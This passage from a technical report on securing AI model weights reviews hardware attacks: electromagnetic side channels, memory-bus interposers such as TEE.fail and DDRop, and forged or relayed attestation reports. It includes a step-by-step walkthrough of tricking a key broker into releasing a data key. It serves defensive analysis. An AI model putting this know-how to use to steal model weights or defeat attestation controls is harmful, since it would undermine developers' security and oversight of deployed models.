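If the signal gets stronger when the input changes from 3 to 5, the weight is 3, and if it gets weaker, the weight is 5. On a real chip, many simultaneous operations hide the difference, so the attacker has to record the signal thousands or millions of times with different inputs, then pick the weight that best predicts the recordings.

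Earlier researchers had recovered weights by measuring the power consumption of simple programmable chips running at about 25 MHz. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first to recover them from GPUs, using electromagnetic measurements of two small NVIDIA boards for edge devices. Its follow-up, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), attacked the tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in large models, and included a first test on a language model.

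| Experiment | Chip | Weights recovered | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | 9,564 parameters of an image model | Up to 20 million |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 parameters of the same type of model | Up to 3 million |
| Kraken, close up | Jetson Orin Nano | All 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny image model | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |
| Kraken, from 1 metre | RTX 4090 | Individual weights of Llama 3.2 1B, some only approximately | 2 million |

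Recording the signals took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano. After that, a computer needed five or six minutes to work out each weight. The image model in BarraCUDA has millions of parameters. The researchers lacked the computing resources to extract them all, but they thought a well-funded company or state could.

The model in the running example has a trillion weights, about 100 million times as many as BarraCUDA recovered from the Jetson Nano. At five minutes each, analysing the 62.5 billion weights on just one of the sixteen accelerators would take one computer about 600,000 years. The work is easy to divide, so a million computers could do it in about seven months, and better methods would reduce the time. But for now, an organisation with that much computing power would probably do better to train its own model.

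The calculation also assumes that the measurements work equally well on a data-center GPU, which none of these studies has shown. The Jetson Nano's GPU has one main processing block and the Orin Nano's has eight, while an H100 has more than a hundred. Horvath and colleagues suggest locating every block and using several probes at once. They removed the heatsinks from their boards to reach the right spots, which is much harder with a chip that uses hundreds of watts.

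Processing many requests together doesn't necessarily hide the weights. On the Orin Nano, increasing the batch from one input to sixteen raised the number of measurements needed from about 300,000 to 500,000.

The test on the RTX 4090 is the closest to a real language model, and the antenna was a metre away behind glass. But the researchers assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to find only the eighth, from among 5,106 possible values. In their three examples, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They describe exploiting these distant signals as "not yet practical".

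An attacker may need to recover far fewer weights if the base model is public. Many companies adapt an open model by training a small set of additional weights, and Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief then has to recover only that set. This doesn't help an attacker steal a frontier model whose base weights are also secret.

Finding a model's architecture is easier than finding its weights. *TPUXtract* (2024) used electromagnetic measurements to recover the settings of each layer, such as its type and size, from a Google Edge TPU with 99.91% accuracy. The tests covered image models including MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50. The Edge TPU is a small chip for devices, not one of the TPUs in Google's data centers. Architecture is also the part of a model that a thief could most easily get in other ways.

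Operators can reduce emissions with metal shielding, which should stop measurements from a distance but won't stop a host who can open the case. Software can also perform the multiplications in a random order, or mix random numbers into them so that the signal no longer matches the weights. Horvath and colleagues warn that mixing in random numbers slows the model down. Operators of large models have little reason to accept that slowdown while the attack is still so far from working on their hardware.

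### Getting at the memory itself

Reading HBM directly would be much quicker than inferring weights one by one. An attacker could try to read the memory after cutting the power, tap its connections while it runs, or open the chip.

**Reading memory after power loss.** Memory chips can keep some of their data for a short time after they lose power. Their cells leak charge, so the system refreshes them many times a second, but some cells hold data for longer than the interval between refreshes, especially when cold. In a cold-boot attack, the attacker chills the memory, cuts the power, and then reads the remaining data by restarting the machine with their own software or moving the memory to another machine. Naskar describes this as a well-documented attack on consumer hardware.

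HBM makes both versions harder. The attacker can't unplug the stacks from the package as they could an ordinary memory module. If they restart the GPU instead, secure boot should reject their firmware, and the genuine firmware can erase the memory before allowing access. To avoid the firmware, an attacker would have to detach the stacks, keep them cold and connect them to a custom reader before the data faded.

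Lin and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which one program recovered web pages or model outputs that another had left in GPU memory. Such attackers don't need to cool the memory, because it never lost power. Erasing memory before giving it to another program prevents such recovery.

**Tapping the connections.** In an H100, 5,120 microscopic data lines connect the processor to its memory through a slice of silicon underneath the chips. CPU memory is far easier to reach because it usually sits in sockets on the circuit board, where researchers have inserted interposers to record or alter the traffic.

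The attacker might not have to tap all 5,120 lines at once. The GPU reads the same weights repeatedly, so an attacker who could tap a few lines at a time could combine the recordings later. They would still have to reach each line without breaking the chip.

Horvath and colleagues used infrared light to photograph the Orin Nano's circuits through its silicon, which helped them decide where to place their probe. They did not have to cut anything because the board leaves the back of the chip exposed. The images showed the chip's layout but not the data in it.

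Reading data from an open HBM stack would be much harder. The weights disappear if the stack loses power for long, so the attacker would have to open it while it was running and keep it cool. Secrets in the chip's fuses survive without power, so they are a more natural target for this kind of attack.

Jain and colleagues argue that someone with physical access could recover plaintext weights from HBM by probing the hardware, even with confidential computing switched on, but they do not demonstrate it. The hardware attack they cite in support recorded PCIe traffic, which an H100 encrypts in confidential mode. Reading HBM is physically plausible, but the evidence on how hard it would be is poor. A government laboratory that had managed it would also have little reason to publish.

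### A host has time and spare chips

NVIDIA does not promise protection against physical attacks or side channels. When Horvath and colleagues reported BarraCUDA, NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. Chip designers commonly take this position. Naskar also assumes that nobody opens the chip, and cites similar assumptions for Arm's and AMD's security technology.

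The position is reasonable if the attacker is a visitor or a technician. Data centers have guards, cameras and locked racks, and someone who has to work quickly and leave the server running can't do much to a sealed package. Protecting every chip against a well-equipped laboratory would raise the price for all customers, most of whom don't face that threat.

But guards don't protect a developer from the host that employs them. A host can take a server out of service, move it to a laboratory and work on it for months. It can also buy identical chips and practise on them. BarraCUDA first studied a second board of the same type to learn where and when it leaked, then used the results to attack the target. The first stage didn't require the secret weights.

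A failed attempt has relatively minor consequences for the host. A host that destroys an accelerator while trying to open it can report a hardware failure and ask the developer to approve a replacement. The developer might notice if one site lost many more chips than others, so it makes sense to track failures and require the host to return broken accelerators. These measures won't reveal an attack that leaves the chip working.

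How much this matters depends on who the host is. A large cloud provider would risk its business by attacking a customer's hardware. A customer running the model in its own building may have less to lose, and a government that has seized a data center has almost nothing to lose.

### Sixteen chips to attack instead of one

Splitting a model across several accelerators (sharding) gives it some protection. In the example, a successful attack on one accelerator yields only 62.5 GB of the 1 TB, so the attacker has to repeat it on the other fifteen to get all the weights.

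Suppose a physical attack succeeds on 90% of chips and destroys the rest. The chance that it succeeds on all sixteen chips at the first attempt is 0.9^16, or about 19%. If the success rate is 80%, the chance falls to about 3%.

These odds improve a lot if the attacker can try again. An operator with a hundred copies of the model has a hundred accelerators holding each share, so a host that fails on one can attack another. The host must make sure that all the shares come from the same version of the model. Because the sixteen accelerators are the same type of chip, the host has to develop the attack only once and then repeat it for each share.

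Chips with more memory weaken this protection. If the model runs on eight B300 chips instead, the attacker needs only half as many successes. With a 90% success rate per chip, the chance of getting all eight shares at the first attempt is about 43%.

An incomplete copy could also be useful. If only a few whole layers are missing, a skilled thief might train replacements for much less than the original model cost. Some large models contain many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. If the operator puts different experts on different chips, a copy missing some of them might still work, though less well by an amount that varies between models.

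Sharding does little against an attacker inside an H100 server's CVM, which handles the shares of all eight GPUs.

### What it would cost to encrypt HBM

Encrypting HBM would protect against someone who taps its connections or reads it after a power cut, but according to Jain and colleagues, the overhead on every memory access would be prohibitive.

Older results support this concern. An H100's memory can deliver about 3,350 GB per second, so encrypting that traffic at full speed would take around 420 of the 8 GB-per-second encryption engines that Zuo and colleagues described in their 2021 paper on SEAL. Their compromise of encrypting only the most influential weights is also a poor fit for frontier models, because a thief could read a large part of the model and try to retrain the rest.

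Naskar proposes a way to avoid most of the delay. The chip encrypts a number based on the data's address to produce a random-looking string of bits, then combines that string with the ciphertext to recover the weights. Because the string depends on the address, the chip can calculate it while waiting for the data. On three test machines, fetching data from memory took 39 to 72 nanoseconds and calculating the string took 4 to 17, so the only extra delay is from combining the string with the ciphertext.

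Naskar estimates that this would reduce memory bandwidth by only 1.6%. That figure comes from a model of the design, not a finished chip, and it leaves out some of the competition for memory in real systems. The design is also for small devices, with a projected speed of 22.1 GB per second. An H100 would have to decrypt data about 150 times as fast. Even if the delay is hidden, the chip still needs enough encryption engines to keep up, and these take up space and use power.

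This method suits weights because they don't change while the model is serving users. It is secure only if the chip never uses the same string for two different pieces of data, which is difficult to guarantee in memory that programs keep overwriting. The chip could therefore encrypt the weights this way and use a more complicated method, or no encryption, for the working data.

"Prohibitive" therefore looks too strong, at least for encrypting only the weights. A chip maker could probably build this protection, but it would use some space and power that could otherwise make the chip faster. Customers may not think that is worthwhile when no theft of weights from HBM has been publicly reported.

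Encryption would not stop the other attacks in this section. After GPUBreach changes the page tables, the GPU would decrypt the weights for the attacker as it would for any program. Naskar's method doesn't protect the page tables either, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. The chip would need a separate check for tampering. Encrypting the memory also doesn't hide the chip's emissions, because they come from calculations on the decrypted weights.

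### Scrambling, erasing and sealing

Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a defence that works on existing GPUs. Inference software normally stores weights in large continuous blocks, in the order the model uses them, so someone who copies the raw memory can easily work out which part is which. CloakLM shuffles the weights within and between layers and scatters them across HBM. It also limits how much spare PCIe capacity an attacker could use to copy them. Jain and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models run at almost normal speed with CloakLM.

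CloakLM's stated aim is to make theft harder, not impossible. The weights are still in plaintext, and the GPU needs a record of where they are. CloakLM assumes that the attacker can't read that record. But GPUBreach found that the GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory, so an attacker who copies all of HBM may get much of the record too. The attacker would still have to undo the shuffling within and between layers.

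CloakLM might delay an attacker who gets only parts of the memory, for example by tapping a few connections. If the GPU stores its 62.5 GB in 2 MB pages, the attacker would have about 30,000 pages to put in order. CloakLM seems worth using if it adds almost no overhead, but a developer shouldn't count on it against a patient host.

Erasing memory is fast. Overwriting all 80 GB of an H100's memory at full speed would take about 24 milliseconds. For the much smaller memory inside an edge accelerator, Naskar estimates 5 to 10 microseconds, using dedicated circuits so that a compromised operating system can't skip the erasure. Choosing when to erase is harder. Erasing memory on restart stops an attacker who boots the same GPU again, but not one who removes the memory stacks while the power is off. The accelerator would need a small energy reserve to erase the data as the power fails.

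A tamper-responding enclosure is designed to detect the attack before it reaches the chip. Banks already use hardware security modules, devices that protect cryptographic keys, and some of these modules have a fine mesh of wires around the electronics. If someone drills through the mesh or opens the case, the device erases its keys.

A tamper-detecting enclosure is much harder to build for an AI server than for a security module. A security module uses little power, while a single H100 can use 700 watts, so the server's enclosure has to let out a lot of heat without leaving openings for probes. Technicians also need to replace parts, and a false alarm could shut down an expensive server. The sensors need their own power supply, or an attacker could disable them by unplugging the server.

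Sealing a server works better when its HBM is encrypted. Without encryption, the server has to erase tens of gigabytes on every accelerator before the attacker can interrupt it. With it, the server only has to erase a 32-byte key inside each chip, which makes the weights in HBM unreadable almost immediately.

The host would still own the enclosure, and could buy several to practise opening them. The developer also needs evidence that the server is still sealed. The attestation described earlier covers the chip's identity, firmware and settings, so unless the sensors' status is added to the signed report, the developer has to trust the host's claim that the seal is intact.

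## Faking the proof that releases the key

Getting weights out of a sealed accelerator is difficult. An attacker may find it easier to make the key broker send the data key to a computer that doesn't protect it. The fourth premise is that the broker releases the key only to genuine approved hardware, but the broker can check the hardware only through the signed reports it receives over the network.

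In the H100 design, the data key goes to the confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the server's CPU, so the attacker mainly has to fake the proof that the broker checks for an Intel or AMD processor. The GPU matters only because the broker also requires a report from it.

The proof can fail in four ways:

- An attacker extracts the key that a genuine chip uses to sign reports, and signs false ones on another computer.
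- An attacker passes on a genuine report from someone else's machine.
- An attacker alters a real CVM after the hardware has measured it or the broker has checked it.
- The vendor's own signing key leaks, or a government forces the vendor to misuse it.

### How encrypted memory gives away a key

Someone who opens a server's case can insert an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket. The interposer picks up only ciphertext from a CVM, but Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt deterministically. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), identical data at the same physical address produces identical ciphertext until the encryption key changes. An attacker who works out what a piece of ciphertext represents can therefore recognise it the next time it appears.

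This is especially damaging when a program signs something. The common type of elliptic-curve signature uses a new secret number, *k*, each time. The program works through *k* a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to pick an entry from a table. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* needs 64 lookups. The table isn't secret, so the attacker can build a dictionary of which ciphertext matches which entry. Watching the 64 lookups then reveals all of *k*.

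Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the private key from the signature. In simplified form, a signature satisfies *s* × *k* = *h* + *r* × *d*, where *s* and *r* are the two halves of the signature, *h* is a hash of the signed message and *d* is the private key. Suppose *h* = 4, *r* = 3 and *s* = 5. An attacker who learns that *k* = 5 can calculate *d* = (5 × 5 − 4) ÷ 3 = 7. Real signatures use much larger numbers, but the calculation is still quick.

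Careful programmers write signing code that takes the same time whatever the key is, so its timing reveals nothing about the key. This doesn't protect the key from someone who can read the ciphertext.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks published in autumn 2025 exploited this weakness on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before the current DDR5.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads data without altering it. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, its interposer costs less than $1,000 to build from second-hand electronics. The researchers used it to extract the attestation key from SGX, Intel's technology for protecting individual programs. They told The Hacker News (2025) that the key lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code outside SGX's protection.

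Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the memory instead, using a module that KU Leuven says costs under 50 euros. The module behaves normally until a switch makes it redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or restore an older version of it. The attack works against both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD had fixed BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, with a software check at start-up, but that check doesn't catch a module that starts redirecting addresses later.

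### TEE.fail

In October 2025, the WireTap team extended its attack to DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). The team built an interposer set-up for under $1,000 using tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser, which records electrical signals. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

The researchers' equipment could monitor only one of the server's sixteen memory channels. They modified the operating system so that the data they wanted passed through that channel, then controlled the protected program's timing to record at the right moments. The attack therefore requires control of the host's software as well as access to the motherboard, and a thief who buys a server has both.

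On Intel machines, SGX and TDX (Intel's technology for CVMs) both depend on one key per machine, the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel certifies. An Intel program running in an SGX enclave uses this key to certify the keys that sign reports. Chuang and colleagues recovered the Provisioning Certification Key by observing a single signing operation. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no protection. The machine they took the key from had Intel's best security status, "UpToDate".

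On an AMD Zen 5 processor, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a CVM. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature didn't prevent this, because it hides encrypted memory from the host's software but not from someone on the memory bus. The extracted keys belonged to an application, though, and did not include the key the processor uses to sign attestation reports. Sakurai notes that Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, which is why an interposer can reach them.

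A thief could still steal the weights from an AMD server without forging a report. The private key that decrypts the broker's reply is in the CVM's memory, and it may leak in the same way when it is used. Chuang and colleagues didn't try this on AMD, but they extracted a comparable key from an SGX enclave belonging to Secret, a blockchain network. That gave them the master key that all the network's nodes share. If every server receives the same data key, a thief likewise has to break only one server to get it.

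Deterministic encryption traded strength for capacity. Intel's older SGX for PCs had stronger memory encryption, but it could protect only 512 MB, too little for a CVM that loads 500 GB of weights. The newer design can protect 1 TB.

### A forged release from challenge to plaintext

Suppose a thief has stolen the encrypted terabyte, and the broker accepts any genuine TDX processor together with any genuine H100. The thief buys a TDX server, extracts its certification key at home and from then on needs only an ordinary computer.

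The broker issues a challenge. The thief's program creates a temporary key pair, then writes a CPU report containing the challenge, the temporary public key and the measurements of the approved inference server. The measurements aren't secret, and a developer that keeps a public log of approved software publishes them. The thief signs the report and sends it with a GPU report obtained from an H100 elsewhere. The broker then checks both reports.

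| Check | Result | What the result actually proves |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge is fresh | Pass | Someone signed the report just now |
| The CPU's certificates lead to Intel | Pass | The signer has a key that Intel certified |
| Nobody has revoked the certificates | Pass | Nobody has noticed the theft |
| The measurements are on the approved list | Pass | The signer knows the approved values |
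| The GPU report is genuine | Pass | A genuine H100 exists somewhere |

The second check has failed. The broker treats possession of a certified key as proof that a certified chip wrote the report, but it no longer proves this once the key has left the chip. The approved measurements are meaningless for the same reason.

The broker then encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, as designed. The thief has the matching private key in ordinary memory, so they can recover the 32-byte data key and decrypt the file without using an accelerator. They can then run the unencrypted copy on any suitable hardware.

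Accepting reports only from a list of specific CPUs would have stopped this attack. Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the machine it came from, so the forged report still identifies that machine, which would not be on the developer's list.

### The borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues tested the GPU part of this deception on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software in TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

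The attack worked without breaking the GPU, because the GPU's report proved that the chip was genuine and had the right firmware but did not identify the virtual machine it was serving. A fresh challenge doesn't solve this, because the attacker can forward it to the computer with the genuine GPU.

Binding the two reports together is harder than it looks. If the developer requires the GPU's report to include a hash of the CVM's public key, an attacker can rent an H100 and supply the hash of a fake CVM's public key, because a GPU signs whatever challenge its current user supplies. Requiring the CPU's report to name the GPU works as long as the CPU's report is genuine, but someone with a stolen CPU key can forge a report that names any GPU.

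Intel's Trust Authority service checks a CVM and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one workflow (Intel (2026)), which is more convenient than using two services and makes an operator less likely to forget one of the checks. However, two valid reports in the same request can still come from machines in different buildings unless something in the hardware ties them together.

The more robust solution is to encrypt the data key so that only the approved GPU can decrypt it. A forged CPU report would then be useless to the attacker, and the key would never cross the CPU's memory bus. This is the single-TEE design, which the H100 doesn't support.

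### Connections that end at the wrong machine

A relay can also work without a stolen hardware key. Many services use TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, to carry attestation reports. In normal TLS, the server presents a certificate proving its name. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard replaced that certificate with attestation evidence. The client can then verify what software the server runs but not which server it has reached, so an attacker can divert the connection to another machine running the same software.

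*Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) examines seven ways of tying an attestation report to the TLS connection that carries it. All of them check the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for possible attacks, Sardar found that four of the methods didn't tie the report to any of the connection's secrets. The other three tied it to the first shared secret but not to the later key that encrypts the application's data. An attacker can therefore get a client to accept a report from one machine while the client is talking to another. Sardar gives a decryption key as an example of what the client might then send.

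The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), it affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The draft standard was withdrawn in July 2026. Sardar recommends attesting after the handshake, once the final keys exist.

People disagree about how serious this is. Sardar stresses that the attacks need no physical access. Sakurai argues that if a report includes the server's certificate, a relay succeeds only when a private key has leaked, which in Sakurai's threat model requires a physical attack. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* describes the problem as one faulty way of binding attestation to a connection, and recommends attesting first and supplying secrets afterwards. Anjuna sells a product that it says already does this. Both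 positions are partly right, because the methods of binding differ. A report that contains only the client's random number is easy to relay, but if the report is tied to the server's key, the attacker must also steal that key.

If the broker checks the report and then sends the data key for encrypted weights over the TLS connection, it relies on that connection ending inside the attested CVM. Sealing the data key to the public key in the report, as in the normal release, removes that reliance, so a developer should insist on it even when the connection is already encrypted. For other secrets, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changes to the application or its certificates.

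### DDRop changes a real machine

On 14 September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), an attack that works without extracting the attestation key. Their interposer makes the memory module discard a write from the processor and stops the error message from reaching the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. The memory encryption does not guarantee freshness, so it cannot detect that the data is out of date.

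DDRop's parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic and forced the server to run its memory slowly, which an operator might notice. DDRop runs at DDR5's normal speed and takes minutes to install. After installation, the attacker works entirely through software, but needs control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware.

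TDX keeps tables that determine which memory each CVM may use. Intel's trusted firmware first fills each new table with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps entries that the attacker put there earlier. The attacker's own CVM can then reach any location in the server's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways that matter for weights.

In the first attack, the attacker switches a victim's CVM into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. Each attempt has a 50% chance of working, so the attacker needs two on average. The attacker then restores the original data, and the victim's attestation status never changes. An honest inference server could therefore lose its data key and weights after passing every check, and repeating attestation every hour wouldn't reveal the theft.

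In the second, the attacker starts a CVM containing a program that exports weights. The processor correctly records its measurement. The attacker then overwrites this record with the measurement of the approved inference server and asks for a report. The processor signs it, and the broker releases the data key to the export program.

In one respect, this forgery is worse for a developer than a stolen key, because the list of known machines doesn't protect against it if the host owns one of the listed servers. The report then comes from the right chip, with current firmware and an unrevoked certificate.

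The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that reading a victim's memory and switching on debug mode worked only in TDX's default setting, logical integrity. An optional setting, cryptographic integrity, detects tampering across CVMs with different keys, but it doesn't prevent the forged measurement, because the attacker is altering their own CVM. Developers should still require the stricter setting if their hosts offer it. DDRop also interferes with CVMs on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the researchers forged reports only on Intel TDX.

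### The same trick without opening the case

Researchers have forged attestation reports on AMD processors with software alone. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) modified the motherboard's start-up firmware, which AMD's design treats as untrusted. AMD's security processor normally writes a table recording who may access each page of memory. The modified firmware sent those writes to the wrong place, so the table never took effect. The attacker could then read a victim's memory, run the victim in debug mode and forge its attestation reports.

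| Attack | Access needed | What it achieves | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Host software and DDR4 bus | Steals Intel's SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Host software and DDR4 bus | Redirects protected memory on Intel and AMD | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Host software and DDR5 bus | Steals Intel's certification key, and application keys on AMD | Out of scope |
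| DDRop | Host software and DDR5 bus | Forges measurements and enables debugging on TDX | Disclosed to Intel and AMD in advance |
| Fabricked | Host software only | Forges reports and enables debugging on SEV-SNP | Patched |

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists fixes for its server processors, the first from 26 November 2025. It also gives the minimum firmware version that a verifier should require for each series, since a malicious host won't install the patch voluntarily. AMD published the advisory on 14 April 2026, more than four months after the first fix. Before then, a broker's operator had little reason to raise the minimum unless they had heard about the flaw privately.

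### What "out of scope" means for each attacker

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change Intel's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

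Companies sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access, and AMD patched the flaw anyway as an extra layer of defence. Memory encryption is harder to change. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes no microcode update can alter the encryption engine in existing processors. Current servers will therefore stay vulnerable until their owners replace them with ones that have a better design, and neither company has promised such a design in these replies.

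Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that memory encryption addresses passive physical attacks, such as reading a removed memory module. Intel and AMD exclude active tampering with a running machine from their threat models and rely on the data center to prevent it. How well the data center can do so depends on who is attacking.

Guards and locked racks help against an outside thief if the broker accepts only listed machines. If it accepts any genuine processor, the thief can attack a second-hand server at home, where the security of the developer's data center doesn't help.

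An insider, such as a technician with a few minutes at the rack, could install a DDRop device but would also need control of the host's software, perhaps through a colleague or stolen credentials. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention that someone could fit an interposer during delivery. Inspecting servers on arrival and recording who opens them would address much of this risk, and assigning hardware and host software to separate teams would also help.

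A host controls the building, the software and the memory sockets. The vendors reply that the developer should trust the host, but the developer uses the technology to avoid having to do so. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, writes that these TEEs "fall instantly to cheap physical attacks". The attacks take preparation, so "instantly" overstates their speed, but a host has time to prepare.

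Flashbots, a blockchain research company, argues that the physical-access gap "barely matters" to a business that has a contract with a major cloud provider, because the business already trusts the provider's security and can sue if something goes wrong (Flashbots). This is true of much commercial computing, but it is less reassuring for a frontier model, because damages could not undo its theft. The argument also doesn't cover a government that orders the provider to cooperate.

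### Revocation and lists of known machines

A broker can reject a stolen key once someone has revoked its certificate, but the theft is hard to discover. Recording traffic on a memory bus doesn't change anything on the chip, and a thief who attacked their own server has no reason to report it.

Vendors can also be slow to withdraw trusted status from vulnerable machines. Unmitigated Risk notes that after researchers disclosed two SGX attacks in 2022, vulnerable machines kept that status for months. TEE.fail is even more awkward to handle because there is no fix to install. A status such as "UpToDate" shows that the owner has installed the available fixes, so a machine exposed to TEE.fail can still have it. To downgrade every exposed processor, Intel would have to downgrade most of its current servers.

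The developer can act faster by keeping its own list of approved processors. Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, lets an organisation sign a certificate for each processor it controls, using the unique identifier that the vendor already puts in the chip's attestation data. The broker checks the vendor's evidence as usual, then confirms that the identifier has a valid certificate from the organisation. To withdraw approval, the organisation revokes the certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

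Several other schemes also try to establish whose machine has produced a report.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, on behalf of a registered cloud provider | AMD SEV-SNP | Mainly for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | Tied to Intel's software |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that controls the machine | Intel, AMD and Arm | Relies on that organisation's physical security |
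| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip | Prototype on Intel TDX | Adds another chip that can fail |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Machines in a shared registry | Registration is expensive |

Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance for customers who know what code is running but not where. It links the confidential virtual machine's report to a report from a Trusted Platform Module, a chip (or a virtual version of one) that records how a machine started. The cloud provider certifies the module. An attacker would then need matching evidence from a machine inside the provider's data center.

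Sakurai criticises this approach as slow, citing about 550 milliseconds for a report from a physical module and 300 for a virtual one. TEE Anchor's check added about 5 milliseconds. The difference hardly matters for weights, since a server may load them once and run for months. The stronger objection is that the modules have had flaws too, some of which an attacker can exploit remotely.

These schemes show that an organisation has vouched for the chip, but they don't measure the machine's location directly. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a neutral party that both sides trust, arguing that the provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain from an attack. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. So these schemes work well against a thief with a server at home, but not against the host itself. They also depend on the organisation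 noticing when an approved machine leaves its possession.

The developer of the example model also knows when its two servers restart. A request for the data key from a listed server that is already running normally is a strong sign that someone has stolen that server's attestation key, so the broker should refuse the request and alert a person. A host can get around this check by claiming that the server crashed, which is another reason to investigate unexplained restarts.

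### One key above every chip

Attestation keys form a hierarchy, and the damage from a leak depends on how high the leaked key is in it. NVIDIA's chain for the H100 illustrates the range of possible damage.

| Private key that leaks | Whose reports the thief can forge |
|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | That chip, with that firmware |
| One chip's identity key | That chip, with any firmware |
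| The provisioning facility's key | Any chip certified by that facility |
| The key for a GPU model | Any chip of that model |
| NVIDIA's root key | Any chip under that root |

Someone with one of the bottom three keys can create a new identity key on a laptop and issue a certificate for it, so they don't need a real chip. Every genuine chip also becomes suspect, because a broker can't distinguish its certificate from a forged one.

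A list of known machines may not help in this case, because if it contains only identifying numbers, the thief can put an approved number in a false certificate. A broker can prevent this by storing each chip's public key when the developer enrols it, since the thief wouldn't have the matching private key. TEE Anchor uses identifying numbers because the attestation keys on these CPUs change with every security update. That makes the list easier to maintain but leaves it exposed to a false certificate from the vendor. For two servers, recording new keys after each update seems worth the trouble.

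Storing the public key offers less protection if the vendor has kept copies of the chips' secrets. Sakurai writes that the TEE vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A thief who stole these copies could imitate the chips exactly.

Recovery would also depend on what leaked. If only a vendor's certifying key leaked, the vendor could create a new one and issue new certificates to chips whose public keys it had recorded at the factory. If the chips' own secrets leaked, new certificates would not help, and owners might have to replace the hardware. Servers that had already loaded their weights could keep running in the meantime, but a developer would have to stop releasing keys to any that restarted.

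No theft of an attestation root key from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA is publicly known, but related failures show that one isn't far-fetched. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole data from NVIDIA and leaked two of its code-signing certificates, which were unrelated to GPU attestation. Criminals then used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them.

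AMD had a different kind of failure in 2025, when Google researchers published EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD's processors checked microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a CPU works. For part of this check, AMD had used an example key from a public standards document and reused it across several generations of processors. The researchers could therefore make their own microcode pass as AMD's, although AMD had never lost its private signing key. A host with administrator access could have used such microcode to undermine SEV-SNP. AMD released updates, and brokers had to start checking that hosts had installed them.

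A government could also order a vendor to certify a false machine or sign malicious firmware. Sardar (2026) raises a version of this concern for Europe, which depends on chip manufacturers elsewhere. The broker would receive a genuine signature, as it would with firmware from a corrupt employee of the vendor. The developer could limit the damage by requiring approval from processors made by two vendors, for example by splitting the data key between an Intel-based and an AMD-based broker. But both shares would still have to be combined in the CVM that decrypts the weights, so an attacker with a false certificate for that CVM's processor could collect them both.

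## Stolen or diverted accelerators that were approved to decrypt

A stolen or diverted accelerator that was approved to decrypt is still a genuine chip with correct firmware and certificates that lead to NVIDIA, so a key broker that checks only those things will accept it. The fifth premise is that approved chips stay with approved holders. If it fails, the thief's chance of decrypting the weights depends on what else they took and how soon the developer finds out.

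### What a removed accelerator keeps

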